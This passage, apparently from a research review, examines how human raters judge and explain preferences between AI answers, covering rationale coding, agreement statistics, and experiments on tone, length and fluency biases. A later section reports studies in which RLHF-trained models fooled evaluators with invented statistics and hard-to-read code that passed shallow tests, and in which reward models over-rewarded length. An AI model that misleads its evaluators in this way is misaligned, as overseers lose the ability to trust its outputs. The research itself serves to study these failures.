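The dataset also shows how discarding difficult cases can raise agreement. A version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was 0.49 for the raters' original labels. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three closest labels for each pair and removed pairs with scattered or nearly balanced votes. This filtering may be reasonable when the aim is clean training data. But if coders dropped every rationale they disagreed about, they would get a high kappa in the same way and lose the vague reasons that a study of heuristics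 most needs to count.

### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can code tens of thousands of rationales in the time a person needs for a few hundred, but researchers need to test it first, usually by comparing its codes with those of human coders. Haverals and Martin used three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to code all 5,846 of their pairs of explanations, and accepted a code only if at least two models agreed. For the 98 pairs that people had also coded, Haverals and Martin treated a criterion as present if both human coders had marked it. For words and sounds, the models found 97% of these cases, and 98% of their marks were right by this standard. For naturalness of voice, they found 93%, but only 38% of their marks were right.

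It isn't clear whether the models or the human coders were wrong. The human coders agreed poorly with each other on naturalness, with a kappa of 0.34, so some of the models' "wrong" marks must be ones that a single human coder had also made. Comparing a model with human coders can't show whether it codes badly or detects what people miss.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) compared how often coders agreed with how an expert judged their work. Three trained people and five language models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, using a codebook with 72 codes. The researchers measured agreement as the number of codes that two coders both assigned to a message, divided by the number that either assigned. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. An education expert then compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing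 who or what had produced them. When the expert clearly preferred either a person's coding or a model's, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. From the agreement figures alone, most researchers would have concluded that the models had failed.

Despite the even split overall, results differed widely between codes. For English language skills, the expert approved 61% of the time when only a model had applied the code and 30% when only a person had. The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on this code, so their agreement seems to reflect a shared habit of applying it too rarely. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adjusting support to pupils at different levels, the expert approved 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its decided comparisons with people, while Claude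 Haiku 4.5 won only 37.3%.

These findings rest on one expert's judgment of one codebook, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Many of the verdicts on single codes also depend on fewer than 20 comparisons. But the expert's verdicts are enough to show that agreement with people isn't a safe measure of quality by itself. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the specific model on the specific codebook, deciding code by code what to delegate to it, and not treating strong agreement between people as proof that they are right. This advice also applies to coding preference rationales.

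For a study of preference labels, the test could go like this:

1. Two people code about 300 rationales that nobody used in writing the codebook or the model's instructions. The set should include plenty of awkward cases, such as "factually correct" with no mention of a check.
2. The model codes the same rationales from the same definitions and copies out a phrase as evidence for each code.
3. Where the model and the people differ, a third person sees both codings in random order, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or rejects both.
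4. If this person mostly sides with the human coders on some code, people should keep doing that code. If the person mostly sides with the model, the human coders have probably been missing something. If neither coding seems right, the definition needs work.

The model will probably do best on reported checks, because raters describe them in concrete words such as "I searched" or "I looked it up." In Liu and colleagues' study, people and models agreed most on codes they could identify from concrete words in the message, and least on codes that required them to infer what a teacher intended. "Good explanation" is much harder to code because it could refer to clarity or to detail.

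Liu and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is a better guide to which cases need a person's review for some models than for others. Human coders had also assigned 83% of the codes that Claude Opus gave with confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 17% of those in its lowest confidence band. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a cutoff there would have sent all its work to a person. Running a model twice is a useful but weak check, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The four models that the researchers reran gave identical codes for 71.1% to 99.2% of messages.

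Even a model that passes will make errors, and with a rare code these can distort the mention rate considerably. Let p be the true share of rationales with a reported check, s the share of these that the model catches, and f the share of the other rationales that it flags by mistake. The model will then flag a share

m = ps + (1 − p)f, so that p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the test shows that s is 0.90 and f is 0.15, and the model flags 30% of the full dataset. The true rate is then (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20. The model overstates the rate by half, even though it catches 90% of checks, because it wrongly flags 15% of the rationales without a check, and these are four times as common as rationales with one.

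The corrected figure is still uncertain. At a true rate of 20%, a test set of 300 contains only about 60 checks, so s is known only to within about 8 percentage points. The correction also assumes the model makes errors at the same rate throughout the data. If the project changes its form or guidelines halfway through, raters will word their reasons differently, and someone should code a new test set by hand.

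## What raters' written reasons have shown

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers on Mechanical Turk to read five short texts each, judge whether a person or a machine had written each one, and explain their judgments. The workers weren't asked which text they preferred, so their comments show what untrained readers notice, but not why they would choose one answer over another. Still, the working conditions were close to those of many preference studies, with minimal instructions and $1.25 for the whole job.

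### What untrained readers write about

The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Each participant saw human writing mixed with the output of one model, either GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3. Participants correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 group and 49.9% of the time in the GPT-3 group, which is no better than chance. The GPT-3 group called about two-thirds of the texts human.

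The researchers coded 150 comments from the GPT-3 group. Two coders labeled each comment, using as many labels as it needed. Of these labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, style and level of detail. Another 25% concerned content, such as whether the text was accurate and made sense, and 28% concerned what the participant thought machines could or couldn't do. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 comments. One typical comment was "Lack of oxford comma. A computer would know better." Another participant judged a text human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about."

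Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, so mention rates alone don't show which verdict a feature led to. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine, and they disagreed in the same way about formality and clarity.

The wording of the questionnaire may have inflated the share of reasons about form. Participants who rated a text "definitely human-written" had to say why. Everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human, and it is easier to suggest a punctuation change than a better plot.

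### Training changed the comments more than the accuracy

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and to be wary of judging by grammar or style, and reached 52% accuracy. Another practiced on three texts, seeing the right answer and a short explanation after each guess, and reached 55%. The third practiced on pairs, one text by a person and one by a machine, and reached 53%. Only practice on single texts produced a statistically significant improvement over no training, and that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

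They coded another 150 comments from the group that had practiced on single texts:

| | No training | Practice on three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels about form | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Labels about content | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Labels about what machines can do | 28.3% | 17.5% |
| Correct judgments | 50% | 55% |

The share of labels about content doubled, while accuracy rose by only five points. Participants may have started to read for content and found few clues there, since the texts stopped soon after 100 words. They may also have picked up the vocabulary of the training. One practice story came with an explanation that it was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere, and participants who had just read that could reuse the phrase for the next text. A developer who trains raters to care about accuracy can likewise expect them to write more about it, whether or not their labels improve.

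A small pilot for the same study compared 22 Mechanical Turk workers with 11 graduate students in language processing. The workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often, while the students were more likely to mention repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. The most accurate participants tended to mention repetition and were less likely to mention style.

### The same cues in experienced hands

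People who write about surface cues can still be good judges. In a later study of authorship, highly accurate judges relied heavily on word choice, though they also noticed subtler qualities such as originality. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether nonfiction articles were written by chatbots, as half of them were. For each article, the freelancers gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, highlights and a paragraph of explanation.

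Four of the nine raters didn't use chatbots, or didn't use them for writing. On a first set of 60 articles, they identified 57% of the machine-written ones and mislabeled about half of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4.03. The other five often used chatbots for writing or editing. They identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones, but were only slightly more confident, at 4.39. These five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

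The researchers tested GPT-4o's instructions on 25 explanations they had coded themselves, then used the model to code the 1,500 explanations that these experts wrote. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, and originality in 23.7%. Vocabulary, sentence structure and grammar are matters of form, which Clark and colleagues' participants also wrote about while guessing at random.

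The experts knew more about the cues than the non-experts did. According to Russell and colleagues, non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while experts knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the experts knew that the opposite was true. A coder who recorded only whether a rater mentioned vocabulary or grammar would give both groups the same codes.

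Surface cues are also better evidence of authorship than of truth. Words that a chatbot uses unusually often help to identify its writing. But skill at using such cues in a detection task wouldn't carry over to judging which answer is correct, because an answer giving the time in Singapore as 8 pm is no more likely to be right if it's written fluently.

Even an expert's cues can stop working. One of the five experts caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model that used more contractions and colloquial phrases. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid the usual giveaways, this expert caught none. Only the expert's written explanations showed why. Casual writing seemed human to this expert, who mentioned formality in 67% of explanations for o1-pro's ordinary articles and 83% for the disguised ones, after never mentioning it in the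 two earlier rounds.

The experts were not typical of frequent chatbot users. One came from the pilot study, where they had scored almost perfectly. The researchers found the others by testing ten people with experience editing chatbot text, of whom only four passed. One of the four non-experts used chatbots every day, though not for writing. So the explanations are unusually accurate judges' descriptions of their own method, and frequent chatbot use may not be enough to make someone that accurate.

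### Experts and lay raters on which answer is better

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their subject. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit forums where members ask for simple explanations or ask historians questions. Some pairs contained a popular human answer and one from a version of GPT-3, and others contained two human answers. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs and justified each judgment in a paragraph.

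For comparison, Xu and colleagues used justifications that lay raters had written in an earlier project on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers from what it found. They coded 50 justifications from each group for nine aspects and marked which aspects had decided each rater's choice.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 justifications, and lay raters mentioned it in 20. Completeness (whether the answer covered everything the question asked) was decisive 12 times for experts and 6 times for lay raters. Lay raters were far more likely to decide based on how concise or specific an answer was. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other aspect in both groups, and did so equally often. That is reasonable for answers meant for beginners, but it means experts who could judge the facts often chose by readability.

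The gap in mentions of accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the forms may explain some of it. The experts' form asked them to compare the answers on a list of points, including factual errors, irrelevant material and whether each answer covered the whole question. The lay raters' explanations were optional. The experts wrote 174 words on average and the lay raters 46, so the experts had more room to mention any given point. The two groups also judged different questions.

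Length should matter less for the decisive aspects, since few choices depend on many things at once. But the numbers for those aspects are small. The difference between 12 and 6 out of 50 is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

Experts did not share a single standard either. In fields with more than one expert, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, with kappa ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Their justifications help explain the disagreements. On a question about how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, one physicist rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves, because the two are different kinds of wave. Another preferred the same answer because the ocean was easy to picture. The physicists had given different weight to accuracy and clarity, but someone who saw only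 their labels would suspect that one of them had made a mistake.

The experts' choices also followed length more closely than the lay raters' did. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices on 68% of 129 pairs. It would have matched the lay raters' choices on 52% of pairs comparing a human answer with one by WebGPT, and on 57% of pairs where both answers came from models. The experts valued completeness, and complete answers tend to be longer, so these figures don't show that they used length as a shortcut. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that vary the length while holding the content fixed.

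One of the experts' justifications suggests that raters can judge completeness by the number of points an answer makes. The question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave two causes, hormones and exposure to the sun, over one that gave a single theory, then added that 95% of cases are hereditary. By that figure, the sun can't explain much. The expert may have had good reasons to doubt the rejected theory, but seems to have given the other answer credit for a second cause without considering how much it explained.

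### Instructions shape the reasons

A much larger collection of reasons comes from Community Alignment, a public dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and roughly 100,000 of these comparisons (44%) include a written explanation. Zhang and colleagues offer the explanations mainly as material for training models, and give examples rather than report how often raters mention each reason.

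Anyone who codes these explanations will need to allow for the instructions. Raters were told to go by their own opinions and values, to ignore what the company or other people might want, and to avoid the influence of news articles and other sources. A rater who followed these instructions would have had no reason to look anything up. The four answers raters chose among also differed in unusual ways. A model had written most of them on instructions to represent diverse values, so many explanations probably concern those values. One rater, for instance, praised an answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace." In the codebook above, this would count as a specific claim in favor of the chosen answer, with no reported check.

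The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, ranked correctness near the top. If raters mentioned correctness less often in Community Alignment, that wouldn't show that they were less careful, because they had different instructions.

Quality control also affects the reasons raters write. During training, auditors graded Community Alignment explanations as low, medium or high quality, and the project expected raters to explain their reasoning in detail. Later it removed people who kept submitting poor explanations or who seemed to use AI to write them. This must have reduced stock phrases, but "it was shorter" would count as a poor explanation even when it was true, so raters who chose a response for that reason may have learned to write something more impressive. Raters also had to write in English so that managers could audit the text, although 66% of the comparisons were in other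 languages.

For 2,582 prompts in the dataset, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, which would be especially useful for studying heuristics. Researchers could compare the reasons of people who made the same choice, like the three raters who preferred an answer with the wrong time in Singapore, and see whether they agreed for the same reason or by coincidence.

### Mentioning accuracy is not checking it

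Experts in Xu and colleagues' study wrote about accuracy more often than lay raters did, but they didn't necessarily check more. On a question about whether the body absorbs all blood clots, a biologist objected to an answer because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. The biologist already knew enough to make this objection without looking anything up. A lay rater in the WebGPT project complained that an answer called one type of chemical bond the weakest, "which its sources don't state." This rater had evidently compared the answer with the documents supplied with it.

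Xu and colleagues give both comments as examples of factuality, but only the lay rater's comes close to meeting the stricter rule for reported checks. The lay rater's comment has a limit that the biologist's doesn't, because a claim can match its source and still be false. Xu and colleagues report that lay raters in that project generally judged accuracy by comparing claims with sources because they lacked the knowledge to do otherwise. Giving lay raters documents may therefore produce more checks than hiring experts, though experts may catch errors that the documents don't cover.

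Other codes for accuracy are looser still. Clark and colleagues illustrate theirs with a participant who said a news article seemed machine-generated because it listed many facts. The participant was commenting on how factual the text looked, and could have done so without checking any of the facts.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study discussed quotations in 22.3% of their explanations, often because they doubted that a real person had said the words. One complained that every expert quoted in an article "speaks the same way", a judgment based on how the quotations sounded rather than on a search for the speakers. These readers did very well without relying on factual accuracy, which the researchers left out of their study because it didn't appear to be a significant cue for them.

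These figures are all counts of what people mentioned, so they can't show how often people checked the answers. A rough estimate should be possible for the experts in Xu and colleagues' study, because the form asked them to give a reference, such as a link to a web page, when they said an answer contained an error. The researchers have published all 260 justifications, so anyone could count how many include a reference.

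## Experiments on assertiveness, fluency and length

Xu and colleagues' figures don't show whether the experts chose longer answers for their length or completeness. A researcher can settle such a question by changing an answer's length but not its correctness, then seeing whether people judge it differently.

The algebra from the first section shows what such an experiment adds to a correlation. There, a rater valued an answer at aC + (ak + d)L, where k was her tendency to overestimate the correctness of long answers and d was her liking for length. Suppose that longer answers also really are more correct, by g for each unit of length. Across ordinary answers, the value she puts on an answer then rises with length at the rate

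ag + ak + d

A correlation between length and preference reflects all three terms. Changing the length while holding correctness fixed removes ag. If the researcher also asks the rater which answer is correct, rather than which one she prefers, her tastes no longer matter and only k remains.

The same reasoning applies to tone. A researcher could show half the raters "It is 8 pm in Singapore" and the other half "I'm not certain, but it may be 8 pm in Singapore." Both statements give the wrong time. If the first group marks fewer errors than the second, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, tone must explain the difference.

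### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with instructions that raters never saw. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. A third asked for very simple language and a fourth for very complex language, while a fifth set of answers had no such instruction. Raters judged 1,500 answers in all.

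The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, and they saw two answers at a time. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. No rater could join more than one group.

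Because the models wrote a new answer for each tone, some tones might have produced more real errors than others. The researchers therefore marked 300 of the answers themselves, more carefully. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers.

| Tone of the answer | Errors found by raters | Errors found by researchers |
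|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer. The same happened with answers that misrepresented the request, for instance by changing a fact from the article they summarized. Raters marked this problem in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters can catch such errors just by comparing the answer with the text in front of them, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain why they found fewer in assertive answers.

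The 300 answers were split over five versions, about 60 each, so the difference between the researchers' own figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. But the finding about raters holds even if the real error rates were equal. In that case raters should have marked about as many errors in each tone, and they marked three times as many in cautious answers.

A bigger problem is that the answers differed in more than tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. A rater is more likely to find a false claim among three than among ten, so some of the gap may come from the amount of checking rather than from trust in a confident tone. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. A stricter experiment would change only the tone of a finished answer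 and keep every claim the same.

An earlier part of the same work suggests how tone could have this effect. Among 900 other answers, the researchers mixed in some that responded to a different request. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors in them, although an answer about the wrong topic is no more likely to be false and the instructions asked raters to judge each kind of error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form a general opinion of an answer, which then influences how they judge its facts. An assertive answer would benefit by making a good first impression. If they are right, some raters who give "more accurate" as their reason are unknowingly reporting little more than that they thought the answer was better.

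Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may come across as more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which way the influence runs. The effects of their instructions are better evidence. Telling a model to be assertive raised its quality scores only slightly, while cautious answers received the lowest scores of all.

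The error-marking raters also gave overall scores, after going through the list of errors. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues report that these scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores of raters who never saw the list. They call this a priming effect, meaning that the list made raters give more weight to errors when scoring. But some of the increase would have appeared without priming, because a rater who marks an error has noticed it and can lower her score for it, while a rater in the other group may have missed it. The average scores barely differed between the groups. Command 52B, one of the models in the first experiment, got 3.59 from raters without the list and 3.51 from raters with it.

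### Doubt is penalized more than certainty is rewarded

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and left out the answer so that its correctness could not influence participants' choices. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

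Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies that opened with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of those with plain openings such as "The answer is", so adding "I'm certain" made almost no difference. People apparently take a plain statement as a confident one. When the reply opened with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. In the Singapore example, answer A would only have had to avoid sounding unsure to win trust.

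Zhou and colleagues also counted expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets of preference labels, because relying on an answer isn't the same as preferring it. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The researchers had expected raters to prefer certainty, but concluded that raters were only biased against doubt.

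A correlation doesn't establish even that conclusion, because the hedged answers may have been worse. Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions and found that only 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were correct, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If the same was true in the preference datasets, a rater who checked every fact would also have rejected more of the hedged answers.

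A reward model trained on these datasets penalized expressions of doubt much more than the raters did. When the researchers gave it questions with only the opening words of a reply, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but real raters chose it only slightly more often. The comparison is rough, because the reward model was trained on complete answers, which are very different from a reply that stops after "I think it's".

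### Length

Reward models exaggerate the preference for length in a similar way. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets. Only the WebGPT dataset contains labels that raters gave directly; the second takes its labels from votes on a technical forum, and the third from a method that generates good and bad answers automatically. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. But when the researchers trained a reward model on these labels, its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

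The reward model agreed with raters' choices on 61.5% of test pairs. Singhal and colleagues then removed training pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, and retrained the model. Agreement fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model seems to have learned mostly about length from these raters. The forum votes evidently contained more information beyond length, since a reward model trained on a length-balanced version of them still agreed with 61.9% of votes.

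When Singhal and colleagues used the ordinary WebGPT reward model to train a language model, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (short pieces of words). Almost all of the improvement in its reward score came from this added length. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement remained.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a language model by rewarding it only for getting closer to a target length. It beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the model trained on raters' labels, which won 58%. The judges were other language models standing in for raters, and may have favored length themselves. Still, length alone can't explain the wins. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time.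 The researchers suggest that training for length also made the answers more descriptive, so they may have been better as well as longer.

So these experiments provide a lot of evidence about reward models but little about raters. Only the 55.7% figure comes from raters, and it could be entirely due to longer answers being more informative.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides better evidence about people. Participants read a language model's answers with explanations and reported how confident they were that the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants were estimating whether an answer was correct, not how much they enjoyed it, so a liking for detail wouldn't produce this result, and it counts as evidence for k in the algebra.

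Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy in general. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), lead author Mark Steyvers describes a disconnect between what language models know and what people think they know. The researchers reduced it by adjusting the explanations to express the model's actual confidence, which also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can evidently make good use of a confident or doubtful tone when it is informative.

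Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length up to a point, then fell as answers became repetitive. Raters marked more factual errors in long answers than in medium-length ones, as expected, since long answers contain more claims. But they also marked more in short answers. Perhaps the short answers were less accurate, or perhaps they made a poor impression that led raters to judge their facts more harshly.

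### Fluency and ease of reading

Fluency is harder to test with recent models, because nearly everything they write is fluent. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked grammar or spelling mistakes in only about 1% of the first 900 answers, and the researchers left such mistakes out of the experiment on tone. Two answers from these models will rarely differ enough in fluency to decide a rater's choice. Fluent writing is more likely to mislead a rater by making both answers look competent, so that she doesn't check either.

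Answers still vary in how easy they are to read, and the instructions to use simple or complex language indirectly test whether this affects raters. No effect appeared in either direction, though both were plausible. A simple statement may seem truer because it takes less effort to read, while long words and technical terms may make the writer look like an expert, as Hosking and colleagues expected. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, so raters missed most of the errors in both, and by similar proportions.

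Complex language did hide repetition. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers and 5.1% of answers written without any instruction, but raters marked it in only 3.2% of each. Raters can notice repetition without looking anything up, so difficult wording may have kept them from reading closely enough to see it.

### Wrong answers that survive a check

Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers from before and after RLHF. This keeps correctness fixed, but the training changed many features of the answers at once, so nobody can tell from the comparison how much any one of them mattered.

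The evaluators' false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the researchers used a reward model built for that task. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the researchers' summary are percentage points, and in relative terms the rate rose by about 60% on both datasets.

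The evaluators also wrote down their reasons, and some of these help explain their mistakes. One question was about the effects of making academic journals free to read. The trained model picked the wrong option and supported it with economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues say it made up. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The evaluator had apparently just accepted the figures in the argument, but a coder might count this reason as a reported check because it is more specific than "more accurate". The untrained model also invented evidence, but people caught it more easily because the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical and the arguments were often self-contradictory.

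The programming evaluators did check the programs. All of them had experience with Python, and they had ten minutes to run each program on their own test cases. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest official tests. After the model was trained this way, evaluators spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

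The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to depend on their tests. One who wrote "I ran it and it works" would have been telling the truth, but running a few easy tests can itself be a heuristic, used in place of the harder job of working out whether the program handles every case. A researcher can therefore judge the risk of error much better from "I tried three small inputs" than from "I tested it".

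Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that training had cut the QuALITY passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model saw no passage, so its reward didn't depend on whether the answer was right. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and could raise its reward only by sounding more plausible.

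Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the QuALITY experiments with full passages, a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't see everything either. They reply that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned it and that a developer would treat it as a bug.

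The criticism mainly concerns where the misleading arguments came from. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, in which evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The original experiment remains good evidence that people short of time can be misled by a plausible argument, but it is now much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce such arguments.

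The re-examination also gives reason for caution in applying any of these numbers to current models. With Llama 2, training had raised the reward while lowering accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages while keeping Llama 3.1, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Hosking and colleagues also used answers from 2023 models, and found factual errors in about a fifth of the answers written without special instructions. Raters now have fewer and probably subtler errors to find. Tone may still affect whether they find them, but the size of the effect may well be different.

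### When raters want length and confidence

Raters may have good reasons to prefer long or confident answers. Some people want the detail, and a confident tone can be useful evidence that an answer is correct. In Zhou and colleagues' second set of experiments, new participants played 50 rounds in which they saw complete answers, chose whether to rely on each one or look it up, and then learned whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. When the system sounded sure only if it was right, participants made the best decision 97% of the time.

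In another version of the game, the system was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81% of its confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but under the game's scoring, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up gains none. A participant who knew nothing about the capital should therefore have relied on every confident answer. Going by tone was a heuristic, but it was also the best policy available in this game. It stops being a good policy when confident answers are no more accurate than hesitant ones, or when checking is easy and mistakes are serious.

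A confident answer also claims more than a hesitant one, so a rater who knows it is 5 am can reasonably prefer "It's 5 am" to "I think it's 5 am". She has no such reason to prefer the confident version of a wrong answer, because it is worse than the hesitant version. Experiments on tone are therefore easiest to interpret when the answers are wrong.

Length is hard to vary without changing something else. Padding an answer tends to make it repetitive, which raters dislike, so an experiment with padded answers could underestimate the effect of length. Adding new facts avoids the repetition but makes the answer more informative. One solution is to add true details that are irrelevant to the question, such as a sentence on the history of time zones, and ask raters only whether the answer gets the time right.

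That last step answers the objection most directly. In the earlier algebra, two raters gave identical preference labels, but one liked length and the other was misled by it. If both raters see a short and a long answer that each give the time as 8 pm, and are asked how likely each answer is to be correct, the first will give the same figure for both and the second will give a higher figure for the long one. Paying for correct verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did, gives both raters a reason to set aside their tastes.

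The study still needs ordinary preference labels to estimate d. Collecting them from other people, as Hosking and colleagues did, is safer because a rater who has just judged whether two answers are correct may choose between them differently. But separate groups give only averages. If the long answer gains a little on both questions, the researcher can't tell whether length misleads most raters slightly or a few raters badly.

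## Whether stated reasons are the reasons behind the choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know what influenced their choices. If so, the reasons a rater writes down may not be the reasons behind her choice. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby picked the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

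### Reasons that sound right

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually explain a choice by judging what could plausibly have caused it, not by remembering how they made it. A stocking's knit or sheerness is a plausible reason to prefer it, while its place on the table isn't. Such an explanation will be right when the real cause is the obvious one and wrong when the real cause seems irrelevant, but it may feel like remembering in both cases.

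In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants reported accurately what had influenced one of their judgments but not another. They read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counselor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their judgments. For judgments of her intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects. For judgments of how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31.

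Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how details like these would affect someone's judgment. Their guesses for judgments of intelligence had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, but their guesses for the other judgments were as inaccurate as the participants' reports. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report is evidence that someone knows what influenced her only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

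A study of preference labels could use the same standard. Researchers could ask people who have never rated anything how much accuracy, length and tone would affect a choice between two answers. Most would probably rank accuracy first and length much lower. If raters' reasons follow the same pattern, raters could have written them from general knowledge of what makes an answer good. The reasons might still be true, but the pattern wouldn't be evidence that they are.

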